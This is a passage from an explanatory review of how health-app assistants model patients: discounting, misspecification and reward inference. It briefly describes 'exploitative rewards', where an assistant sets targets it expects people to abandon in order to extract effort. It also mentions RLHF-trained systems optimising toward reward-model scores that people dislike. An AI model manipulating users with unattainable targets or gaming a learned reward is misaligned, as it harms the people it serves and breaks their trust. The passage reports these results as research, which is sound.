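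For imperfect choice, the low and high noise levels were 0.05 and 0.2. Patient A, two steps from the goal, would skip about one session in 22,000 at the low level and one in 13 at the high level. The assistant's candidates had noise levels between 0.01 and 0.3, so its model already allowed for such mistakes. The result at the high level was therefore probably poor more because such people are hard to keep going than because of a fault in the model.

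The simulated people in these tests differ less from the chainworld model than the word "misspecification" suggests. In the first ten tests, the person is still a chainworld planner, but one number fluctuates or the person occasionally makes mistakes. The fluctuations are independent from step to step and centre on an average that the assistant can learn. None of the tests covers a long departure from the model in one direction, as when a patient has a bad month or gradually tires of the app's messages.

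### Progress and burden

Only the last two tests change the structure of the person's problem. The person moves on an eight-by-five grid, and these tests shift the goal away from its corner by one square (low) or four (high). Two squares can then be equally far from the goal but at different distances from quitting, so the assistant's chain can represent only one of the two distances correctly.

With the goal one square out of place, the chain with the correct distance to the goal earned −10.11, and the chain with the correct distance to quitting earned −21.18. Patient A's case suggests why. On a three-session course, patient A needs one message, before the first session. If the app counts only two remaining steps, it sends no message that day, the only day when one would have worked.

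Nofshin and colleagues conclude that a designer can leave out some of the reasons why people quit, provided the app measures progress well. For a physiotherapist, a reliable test of joint strength is therefore more useful than a long questionnaire about motivation. The conclusion holds for small departures from the chain model, but when the goal was four squares out of place, the best competing method outperformed both chain models.

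The other parameter the paper singles out is burden. When burden varied, even the oracle earned less reward. The paper suggests that the app should record things that predict burden, such as mood.

However, this comparison depends on the scale of the noise. The average burden was much smaller than the average goal reward, but both varied by the same absolute amount. At the high noise level, a session that felt like −0.6 on average could feel like −3.1 or +1.9, while a goal worth 10 on average stayed between 7.5 and 12.5. For patient A, three steps from the goal, changing the burden by 0.5 at every session changes the value of pursuing the goal by 0.875, while changing the goal's reward by 0.5 changes it by only 0.0625. If the burden and the reward each change by 10 per cent instead, the effects are much closer, at 0.175 and 0.125.

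Measuring burden still makes sense, because how unpleasant a session feels probably varies more from day to day than how much someone wants a healed shoulder. The simulations assume this variation and don't provide evidence for it.

### Several errors at once

Errors that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and Nofshin and colleagues did not test how errors combine. Suppose the assistant's model sets the burden at −1 and predicts that a message will raise patient A's γ to 0.7, which is enough for the patient to exercise when three steps from the goal. If the true burden is −1.2, pursuing the goal is worth 0.80 after the message and quitting is worth 0.70, so the patient still exercises. If the burden is −1 but the message raises γ only to 0.67, the values are 0.89 and 0.67, and the patient again exercises. With both errors, pursuing the goal is worth 0.46 and quitting is worth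 0.67, so the patient quits.

The tests also assume that the assistant knows how to translate a person's real situation into a position on the chain. Nofshin and colleagues consider this reasonable in physical therapy, where an expert is likely to know what patients count as progress. In other settings, the assistant would have to learn this along with the parameters.

*Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, 2023) simulates a walking app that can send a message for people who are stressed, a message for people who are not, or a general one. The app infers stress from a sensor that is wrong between 10 and 41 per cent of the time. A message that fits adds up to 200 steps, and a general message adds up to 50. A message that doesn't fit adds none and raises the risk that the user abandons the app, and three in a row are enough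 to make them leave.

Assistants that received the probability of stress did significantly better than assistants that received only the more likely answer, because the probability lets an assistant send the general message when the sensor reading is uncertain. Karine and colleagues also hid the user's habituation and risk of leaving. This badly hurt the performance of methods that learn how much each situation is worth, but had much less effect on methods that adjust the policy directly. They did not limit the amount of training, so an app with a single user would do worse.

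A chainworld assistant treats the patient's position on the chain as certain. If the strength test is unreliable, it could instead plan with a 70 per cent chance that three steps are left and a 30 per cent chance that two are. It would then send patient A the message, because a needless message lowers its reward far less than losing the patient does.

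## Does it matter that people do not discount at a constant rate?

The chainworld patient multiplies a reward by the same γ for every step of delay, so a reward t steps away keeps a share γᵗ of its value. Economists call this *exponential discounting*. But in many experiments, people and animals behave more as if they divided a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, and a larger k means a more short-sighted person. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward, while the tenth removes only one eleventh of what is left, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026).

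### Changing one's mind

Suppose patient D discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. On Thursday evening, D can watch a film, which is worth 0.5 straight away, or do the exercises, which bring pain relief worth 1 on Saturday. The table gives the value of each option on Monday, when D plans the week, and on Thursday. The two lower rows are for patients who discount exponentially.

| Discounting | Monday: film | Monday: exercise | Thursday: film | Thursday: exercise |
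|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 (patient D) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On Monday D plans to exercise, but on Thursday D watches the film. Only the delays have changed. Psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. It can't happen with exponential discounting, because shortening both delays by three days multiplies the value of both options by the same number.

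*Time Preference* (Cheung, 2024) concludes that steady impatience makes people choose near-sightedly in general, but does not specifically predict that they give in to temptation or have problems with self-control. Predicting those problems requires a form of discounting under which preferences can change as time passes. The BMRL patient with γ = 0.5 would already say on Monday that Thursday's session isn't worth doing, whereas many real patients sincerely intend to do it.

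### Why planning becomes harder

The Bellman equation discounts tomorrow's value by a constant multiplier γ, but no single multiplier works for patient D. A reward of 10 that arrives tomorrow is worth 5 today and 10 tomorrow, so the multiplier is 0.5. If the reward arrives a day later, it is worth 3.33 today and 5 tomorrow, so the multiplier is 0.67. A planner can't compute today's total from tomorrow's total alone, because it also needs to know when each reward arrives.

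Moghimi and colleagues restore the equation by letting the multiplier depend on the time since the start, so the best action depends on the date as well as the patient's state. They find the plan that is best as judged at the start and assume that the person sticks to it. Their method would describe patient D only if D exercised on Thursday because of Monday's decision.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, instead use the fact that a hyperbolic discount is an average of exponential ones. With k = 1, for example, averaging γ² over all values of γ from 0 to 1 gives 1/3, the hyperbolic discount for two steps. A planner can therefore solve the problem for many values of γ and average the results. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that the resulting policy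 does not change with time, so it fails to reproduce preference reversals.

### Discounting as a belief about risk

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that beliefs about risk can produce both forms of discounting. As Fedus and colleagues explain the argument, a promised reward may vanish before it arrives, so the person multiplies its value by the chance that it survives. If the risk per unit of time is a known constant λ, called the *hazard rate*, the chance that the reward survives for time t is exp(−λt), which gives exponential discounting with γ = exp(−λ).

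Now suppose the person doesn't know the risk. They think a reward's daily chance of surviving is either 0.9 or 0.1, and consider both equally likely. The chance that it survives one day is 0.5. For two days it is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and for three days 0.365. The first day of delay therefore halves the reward's expected value, the second reduces what remains by 18 per cent, and the third by 11 per cent. The percentage falls because a reward that has survived so far is probably one with the 0.9 chance.

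Sozou let λ take any positive value, with an exponential distribution whose mean is k. Averaging over it gives exactly the hyperbolic form:

∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt).

Sozou's account explains why people are more patient about distant choices than near ones, but not why patient D changes their mind. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that it predicts the opposite change. If the pain relief is still on offer on Thursday, D has learned that the risk is lower than they feared, and should be more willing to wait than on Monday.

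Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird may wait for blackberries, which have more calories than raspberries but probably ripen later, partly because they might ripen early. Each day that nothing ripens makes an early harvest less likely. This reduces the expected value of the larger reward more, so the bird eventually switches to the raspberries. Switching is the better choice in the situations that shaped the bird's urges. If some human reversals work this way, an assistant that treats every change of mind as a fault will sometimes be wrong.

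### A constant rate that errs on the safe side

Moore and colleagues asked whether an assistant needs to model hyperbolic discounting to help a person who discounts hyperbolically. If a well-chosen constant γ leads to good interventions, the assistant can keep the Bellman equation. Economists often replace hyperbolic discounting with a constant γ by treating the hazard rate as known and equal to its mean. This *mean hazard rate* method gives γ = exp(−k).

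In Moore and colleagues' model, a person moves through states until they reach one they cannot leave. This final state is either the goal, which is worth 1, or a distractor worth between 0 and 1, such as watching television instead of exercising. Each step on the way may be burdensome. The assistant can make the person more far-sighted for one step or do nothing.

Moore and colleagues compare the assistant that uses a constant γ with one that models the person's true hyperbolic discounting. A *missed intervention* is a state where only the hyperbolic assistant would intervene, and a *needless intervention* is one where only the constant-γ assistant would. They regard a missed intervention as worse, because the person then fails to reach the goal, while a needless one merely annoys them. They therefore look for a γ that causes as few needless interventions as possible without causing any missed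 ones.

A constant γ is *conservative* if it predicts that the person will choose the distractor whenever the real person would. If the assistant uses a conservative γ and also assumes that its message will raise γ to 1, there are no misses. The assistant stays silent only if it expects the person to reach the goal anyway or expects the message to fail. A conservative γ keeps it from wrongly expecting the person to reach the goal. The assistant never expects the message to fail, because someone with a γ of 1 doesn't discount at all and so picks the larger reward, which is the goal.

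Because the proof assumes a perfect message, its assistant can never conclude that a person is beyond help. It will therefore also send messages to people on whom they have too little effect.

To find the conservative values of γ, Moore and colleagues assume that there is no burden, that actions have certain results and that people choose without mistakes. Let the distractor be ℓ steps away and worth r, with the goal Δ steps farther. The reward comes with the last step, so a reward ℓ steps away has a delay of ℓ − 1. The hyperbolic person prefers the distractor, or is indifferent, if

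r ≥ (1 + k(ℓ − 1)) / (1 + k(ℓ + Δ − 1)).

A person with a constant γ does so if r ≥ γ^Δ. For γ to be conservative, γ^Δ must be no larger than the fraction above. How large γ can be thus depends on the two distances, which an assistant in a new environment may not know. The limit is strictest when ℓ and Δ are both 1, and it then becomes

γ_safe = 1 / (1 + k).

This is the hyperbolic person's discount for the first step of delay. They are most impatient at that step, so applying its discount to every step can only underestimate their willingness to wait.

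Moore and colleagues also prove that a larger γ leads to needless interventions over a narrower range of rewards. This is a reason to prefer γ_safe, which equals 1/(1 + k), to the γ given by the mean hazard rate, exp(−k), which is always smaller. With k = 1, γ_safe is 0.5 and the mean hazard rate gives 0.37. The next table uses both values for a goal three steps away and a distractor one step away.

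| Model of the person | Value of the goal | Distractor worth 0.2 | Distractor worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (true) | 0.33 | Person needs no help | Person needs help |
| γ_safe = 0.5 | 0.25 | Silent | Intervenes |
| Mean hazard rate, γ = 0.37 | 0.14 | Intervenes needlessly | Intervenes |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.64 | Silent | Misses the intervention |

In this example, γ_safe still causes a needless intervention if the distractor is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. With the mean hazard rate, the range is more than twice as wide, from 0.14 to 0.33. The gap between the value calculated with γ_safe and the person's actual value grows with the distance to the goal. A person with k = 1 values a goal ten steps away at 0.1, but the model with γ_safe gives it a value of 0.002.

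### Better predictions, worse help

Moore and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people who discount hyperbolically, using 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with five runs in each. Every MDP had 8 to 20 states, one goal and one distractor worth between 0.1 and 0.5, and k ranged from 0.1 to 5. These simulations added a burden, occasional mistakes by the people, and messages whose effect differed from person to person. Most of the assistants also had to learn the transitions (which state each action leads to).

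An oracle had full information from the start. The hyperbolic assistant was given the person's true k and the true effect of its messages, and it averaged over 500 values of γ using Fedus and colleagues' method. One assistant fixed γ at γ_safe, another at the mean hazard rate, and a third at γ_safe plus 0.2. Another learned γ from behaviour, and the last intervened at every step.

The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, but the assistant that modelled them that way earned less reward than those that assumed a constant discount factor γ. It predicted the people's values more accurately but missed more interventions. It matched the oracle when Moore and colleagues gave it the true transitions, so its trouble came from planning with transitions it had only partly learned. Raising the number of samples to 2,000 didn't help, nor did four other ways of computing the average, and all of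 these took far more computing time.

This is another case of objective mismatch, in which the model that predicts better leads to worse decisions. Suppose the goal is four steps away and the next step leads to a distractor worth 0.3. A person with k = 1 values the goal at only 0.25, so they need help. If the assistant wrongly thinks the goal is three steps away, the hyperbolic model gives it a value of 0.33 and the assistant stays silent. With γ_safe, the same mistake gives a value of 0.25, so the assistant still intervenes. γ_safe underestimates how much the person values distant rewards, which can offset errors about the environment.

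This pessimism raised the designer's reward, because an intervention subtracted far less than a failure. It also led to few needless interventions, at a rate of 0.075 with the mean hazard rate and lower still with γ_safe, compared with 0.8 for constant intervention. Adding 0.2 to γ_safe led to more misses and a lower reward.

γ_safe outperformed the mean hazard rate most for very short-sighted people, but did slightly worse for the most far-sighted. Its advantage over learning γ from behaviour was largest when the goal was close and data were scarce. Moore and colleagues suggest starting with γ_safe and adjusting it as evidence about the person builds up.

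Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalises. Every episode started in a state where the person needed help, which favours assistants that intervene readily. The assistants with a fixed γ also assumed that their messages worked perfectly, while the hyperbolic one used the true effect. Some of the hyperbolic assistant's misses may therefore have come from using this accurate estimate. Moore and colleagues did not test a hyperbolic assistant that assumed its messages worked perfectly, or one that deliberately overestimated k. The experiment is good evidence for leaning towards intervention while the environment is uncertain, but weaker evidence that the exponential form itself helps.

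The method also requires k. Moore and colleagues propose measuring it with an existing questionnaire about money, and note that the hyperbolic model and the mean hazard rate need k too. Overestimating k preserves the guarantee, because it makes γ_safe smaller and therefore still conservative, but underestimating k can break it. If the questionnaire gives 0.5 for a person whose k is 1, γ_safe is 0.67 and the goal in the table has a modelled value of 0.44. The assistant then misses every case where the distractor is worth between 0.33 and 0.44.

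Some known flaws in such measurements bias them in the harmless direction. Cheung explains that people may choose the earlier payment because they doubt that the later one will come, or because a second helping of something pleases them less than the first. Researchers who overlook these reasons will overestimate how impatient people are.

### Present bias and commitment

Moore and colleagues left out preference reversal because it would require a person who replans as time passes. The people they model discount hyperbolically but never abandon an earlier plan. So the experiments show that an assistant does not need to know the exact shape of the discount curve, but they do not show that it can ignore changes of mind.

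Behavioural economists usually model these changes with *β–δ discounting*, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The person counts an immediate reward in full and multiplies a reward t steps away by βδᵗ. Here δ corresponds to γ, and β is an extra factor applied equally to every delayed reward. A β below 1 represents *present bias*, and a β of 1 gives exponential discounting.

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, on Monday the film on Thursday is worth 0.21 and the exercises 0.39. On Thursday the film is worth 0.5 and the exercises 0.45. The preference reverses only on Thursday, when the film becomes immediate. Under hyperbolic discounting the reversal can come earlier, and patient D is already indifferent on Wednesday.

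How often this happens depends on β. In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption. If δ is 0.95 and β is 0.94, a patient facing this choice changes their mind only if the film is worth between 0.85 and 0.90. If β is 0.75, the range is 0.68 to 0.90. Present bias therefore changes the choice only when the two options are close in value. Because present bias is weaker for money, questionnaires about money may understate short-sightedness about exercise, and errors in that direction cause misses.

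A person who foresees that their preferences will change can act against the change. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) shows that inconsistent preferences give people a reason to restrict their own later choices, using what is called a *commitment device*. It analyses savers who hold an asset that they must start selling one period before they get the money, so they can't spend it on impulse. *Commitment*, a text on behavioural economics, uses the example of Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the sirens. Dasgupta and Maskin mention savings accounts that lock money away until Christmas and experiments in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to the patient choice.

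For patient D, an app could offer on Monday to book a supervised session for Thursday, since D would accept on Monday but refuse on Thursday. An assistant using γ_safe would miss this opportunity because, with γ = 0.5, it predicts that D prefers the film on both days and would turn the booking down. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an assistant with an exponential model can plan commitment devices at all.

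### Setting targets for a present-biased person

Besides deciding when to send a message, an assistant might set targets and divide up rewards. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) work out how to do this for a β–δ discounter who has a fixed number of days to reach a target and gets a reward for reaching it. Progress of x in one day takes effort xᵅ, with α greater than 1, so cramming is disproportionately hard. Each day the person chooses the plan that looks best and carries out that day's part, without foreseeing that they may later change their mind.

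A person has a target of six hours of exercise in two days, with a reward of 28, α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On the first day, the best plan is two hours now and four tomorrow. The effort seems to be 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 and the reward 0.5 × 28 = 14, so the person starts. On the second day, four hours take an effort of 16 and the reward still seems worth 14, so the person quits, having done only two hours. With a target a tenth lower, at 5.4 hours, they would do 1.8 hours on the first day. The remaining 3.6 hours would take an effort of about 13, which is less than 14, so they would finish and do nearly three times as much exercise.

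Akagi and Kurashima prove that for every δ there is a threshold for β below which some combination of target and reward will make the person start and then give up. Above the threshold, no combination will. For α = 2 and δ = 0.95, the threshold is between 0.51 and 0.71 by their formulas. The average β of 0.75 for non-monetary rewards is just above this range, so with these settings the model predicts quitting midway for people with more present bias than average. In their calculations, a lower δ raises the threshold. With exponential discounting, nobody quits midway in their model or in the chainworld.

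The best target depends on whether β is above or below the threshold. If β is above it, starting is hardest, so the assistant should set the largest target the person is willing to begin. If β is below it, the last day is hardest, so the assistant should set the largest target the person will still finish. An assistant that knows only how impatient someone is overall can't tell which rule applies.

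These rules assume that the person must be able to earn the reward. Without that condition, an assistant that maximises exercise may get more of it by promising a reward for a target it knows the person will abandon, because the person will exercise for a while before quitting. Akagi and Kurashima find that such *exploitative rewards* are most effective for people with a low β and a high δ, who care about the distant reward but keep putting off the effort. They warn that repeated failure could damage people's confidence and their trust in whoever designed the scheme, and that the most present-biased people would lose most.

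Splitting the reward is a less troubling way to keep people going. The assistant divides the period into shorter ones, each with its own target and part of the reward, and announces them one at a time. Akagi and Kurashima give an algorithm that finds the best division exactly. Over 100 days, the best division has shorter periods when δ is lower. With α = 2 and δ at or below 0.6, the assistant should give a reward every day, whatever β is. For values they consider realistic (0.5 to 0.9 for β and 0.90 to 0.99 for δ), small changes in δ alter the best schedule considerably.

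The long-run rate δ may also matter outside the model. Akagi and Kurashima cite a field study of credit reports in which δ predicted loan defaults better than β did. This gives some support to BMRL's focus on a single steady rate, although repaying a loan is very different from doing shoulder exercises.

The advice also depends on which kind of non-constant discounting the designer assumes. Akagi and Kurashima compare their results with those of their earlier model, in which time is continuous and people discount hyperbolically. In that model, exploitative rewards never increase progress, and the assistant should always split the reward as finely as possible. With β–δ discounting, exploitative rewards sometimes work, and the best division varies from person to person. They do not know exactly why the models' results differ, and they call for experiments to find out which model predicts people's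 behaviour better. Until then, a designer could justify either daily or weekly badges, depending on the model used.

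## What happens when the assistant infers a person's wants with the wrong model?

So far, the patient has told the assistant the goal. If the person doesn't state a goal, the assistant has to infer their wants from their actions, a task called *reward inference*. A mistake about how the person plans can then lead the assistant to misjudge what they want.

As when it learns a patient's parameters, the assistant judges each candidate reward function by how likely it makes the observed behaviour. For this it needs a model of how wants turn into actions. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model:

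P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and planning well afterwards. When β = 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they come closer to a perfect planner. The noise level in the earlier examples is 1/β. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes this model as one of the two classical choices, along with a model of a person who makes no mistakes. Training language models on human preferences uses a closely related model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards.

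A Boltzmann-rational person makes random mistakes, and serious ones are rare. Short-sightedness, by contrast, pushes every choice in the same direction. Suppose patient E can rest this evening, which is worth 1 straight away, or do exercises that bring pain relief in three days. E wants the relief badly, so it is worth 10. But E's discount factor γ is 0.3 per day, so tonight the relief counts for only 0.27, and E rests.

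The assistant doesn't know whether the relief is worth 10 or 1 to E, and at first considers both equally likely. The table shows how often E would rest in each case, with β = 1.

| Value of the relief | Chance of resting if γ = 0.9 | Chance of resting if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 1 | 57% | 73% |

An assistant that wrongly assumes E is far-sighted, with γ = 0.9, concludes from this one evening that there is a 99.7 per cent probability that E hardly cares about the relief. With the correct γ, the probability is 52 per cent, because a short-sighted person would probably rest whether or not they cared about the relief. More evenings of resting make the first assistant surer of its mistake. If it then tries to give E what E seems to want, it will help E to rest.

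### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

The damage from such mistakes is hard to measure in real people, because nobody knows their true rewards. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation that a perfect planner would solve.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
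|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Make better actions only more likely | Random mistakes |
| Chances of each outcome | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between them | Too much or too little confidence in controlling events |
| Chances of each outcome | Give more weight to good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Shrink large amounts and weigh losses differently from gains | Loss aversion |
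| Adding today's reward to later value | Move from the sum towards the larger of the two | Caring about the peak of an experience |
| Discounting | Lower γ, stop after a few steps or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

The main test used 20 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The assistant watched the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its probabilities exactly, so any error came from its model of the person. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true rewards, so lower was better. An assistant that watched nothing and gave equal probability to all 64 candidates would score 4.16.

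The assistant's inferences were much worse when the person had a systematic bias and the assistant assumed they were Boltzmann-rational. Inferring with the wrong model could be worse than not inferring at all. With patient E, the assistant started with an even guess and ended up almost certain of the wrong answer. The assistant's choice of model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a grid that has a nearby reward and a more distant one. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearby reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so an assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality overestimates how much the person values the nearby reward.

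An assistant that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed random mistakes. This was also true when the person looked only a few steps ahead and the assistant attributed their behaviour to a low γ, or the other way round. This is encouraging for BMRL because a designer can be fairly sure that many patients are short-sighted without knowing how short-sighted each one is.

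### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues found that biased planning can reveal more about a person's rewards than perfect planning does, as long as the assistant models the bias correctly. This was true, at some strength, of every bias they tried except loss aversion. With 30 observed steps, moderate optimism worked best.

For example, patient A, with γ = 0.5, keeps going two steps from the goal but gives up three steps away. An assistant that knows the other parameters can infer that the healed shoulder is worth between 8 and 18. A patient with γ = 0.99 and the same burden would complete all three sessions whether the shoulder was worth 5 or 50, so the assistant could infer only that it was worth more than about 4.

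In a driving simulation, the assistant watched a car merge and had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the assistant learned almost nothing. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. For these three-step drivers, the assistant's average score corresponded to a probability of about one half for the true rewards, up from one quarter.

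Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect planner always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by a little or a lot, while a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse one more often when the difference is small. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems such a person's policy reveals everything about their rewards, while a perfect planner's reveals nothing.

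These gains depend on a precise model of the bias, which an assistant will rarely have. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work for teaching a robot to drive, but it does not help an app whose user is trying to become less short-sighted.

### How small errors can become large ones

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about what the person wants. They proved that it may not, but that it does under certain conditions.

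Both theorems measure the model's error by the *KL divergence* between the person's true policy and the assumed one. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the assumed policy gives less probability to what the person does. The error in the inferred wants is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

The pessimistic theorem applies to problems with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to push. For any such problem, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is as close as you like to the assumed one in every state, but whose wants the assistant gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

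Suppose a patient sets the difficulty of an exercise on a dial from 0 to 1. Most people who like gentle exercise choose settings near 0. This patient likes gentle exercise too, but is also intensely attracted to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that the patient hardly ever lands in it, so their policy is almost identical to the one the assistant assumes. If the assistant sees only one session, with the dial at 1, it concludes that the patient likes hard exercise. With a correct model, it would have recognised the quirk, which only people who like gentle exercise have.

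The optimistic theorem rules out people like this by requiring the policy to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c. It can therefore have only one peak. If raising a reward has already made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. When both the true and the assumed policy meet this condition,

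expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the error itself by about 30 per cent.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary behaviour can break the condition. In a small grid they describe, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The bound also becomes loose when c is small, and c must be small if behaviour hardly depends on the person's wants. For example, a very short-sighted patient ten steps from the goal skips the exercises whether a healed shoulder is worth 5 or 15, so the theorem guarantees little about how well an assistant can infer that value.

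### What the bound says about false beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also worked out how D depends on two particular errors. If the assistant is wrong about what the person believes, D is at most proportional to the largest difference between the believed and the assumed transition probabilities. If it is wrong about the discount factor,

D ≤ 2 |A| R |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

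where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the true one. So as the assistant's estimate of γ improves, the limit on the error shrinks towards zero.

The formula shows that the error disappears as the model becomes perfect, but the limit is far too high to guarantee a small error for a particular patient when the model is only good. With two actions, rewards of up to 10, an assumed γ of 0.90 and a true γ of 0.89, the formula allows a D as large as 36. Even an assistant that expected the patient to exercise or skip with equal probability would never have a D above 0.69.

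The experiments are better evidence that moderate errors do moderate damage. Hong and colleagues simulated people in three small grids with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1 and patches of lava. Some of the people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, while others were short-sighted. The assistant assumed that they planned well apart from some noise. Its error about the value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the difference between the policy it assumed and the one the person followed. The same pattern appeared with players who misjudged their engines or were still learning in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad.

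Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A neural network learned to imitate these players. The assistant had to infer where the landing pad was, using a model that the researchers gradually shifted from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The assistant's error fell steadily as the model improved. This is a favourable test, since the assistant had to infer only one number and the model moved straight towards the truth. Designers improving a model of patients might correct one bias but leave another that the first had been cancelling out.

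The two theorems are compatible because they guarantee different things. The proof of the pessimistic theorem starts from the observed actions and constructs a person with a quirk at exactly those actions. The optimistic theorem excludes such sudden quirks and averages over all the data a person might produce, so an unlucky sample has little effect on the average.

### An error in the discount factor alone

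Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If a healed shoulder is worth 0.01 to one patient and −0.01 to another, their rewards are close together, but the patients want opposite things. If one patient's rewards are all twice another's, the rewards may be far apart, but the patients rank every policy in the same order. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that depends on how reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

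By this measure, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. An error in β does no harm, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. But an assistant that weighed the patient's wants against the nuisance of its messages would still need to know how strong those wants are.

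The result about γ relies on pairs like patient A and the hypothetical twin, whose enjoyment of one session and soreness the next day cancelled out. Suppose two such patients have a true γ of 0.51, and the second feels an extra joy of 204 at a session and an extra, unavoidable pain of 400 the next day. An assistant that assumes γ = 0.50 sees the same behaviour from both patients and draws the same conclusion about them. But at γ = 0.50 the second patient's extra joy and pain add up to +4, enough to change which plan is best, so by its own calculation the assistant must be wrong about at least one of them. The smaller the error in γ, the larger the joy and pain have to be, and the theorem doesn't limit their size.

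Few real patients are like the second one, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single counterexample is enough. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true rewards are still allowed. The chainworld restricts them by keeping the burden the same at every session. Hong and colleagues' experiments restrict them further, to one unknown number, which helps explain why small errors did so little damage there. An assistant with a simple reward model is therefore safer from strange pairs of patients like these, but it will misread anyone whose wants are more complicated than the model allows.

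In 2024 Skalse and Abate did not settle whether hyperbolic discounting has the same weakness. Their 2025 theorem on identifiability suggests that it does, because the theorem provides similar pairs of reward functions for almost any two ways of discounting that differ over the first step of delay.

Acting on the inferred wants can make an error worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of how developers train language models on people's preferences, points out that a reward model can fit the existing data well and still be a bad target. Training pushes the system toward whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the data, such as long, repetitive answers that people dislike. Similarly, if a patient always picks the shorter of two exercise sessions, a health app may infer that shorter is better and end up recommending no exercise, an option it has never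 seen the patient choose.

### Options the person did not have

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

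If the assistant is wrong about which options a person had, it can infer the opposite of what they want. Suppose a patient dislikes long sessions, but their leaflet offers only a 60-minute routine and a 50-minute one, so they choose the 50-minute one. The assistant doesn't know about the 60-minute routine and thinks the patient could also have chosen sessions of 10, 20 or 30 minutes from the app. It therefore believes the patient picked the longest session available, and concludes that they like long sessions.

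Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of wrong list in four simulated grids, with 24 cases of each kind. *Regret* in the table is the reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, so a negative number means the wrong list helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
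| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The patient with the leaflet is an example of the error in the bottom row, the only kind that can make the person's choice look like the worst on the list. Even with this error, the wrong list usually made no difference, since the median regret was zero for all five kinds. The average was high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached almost 25.

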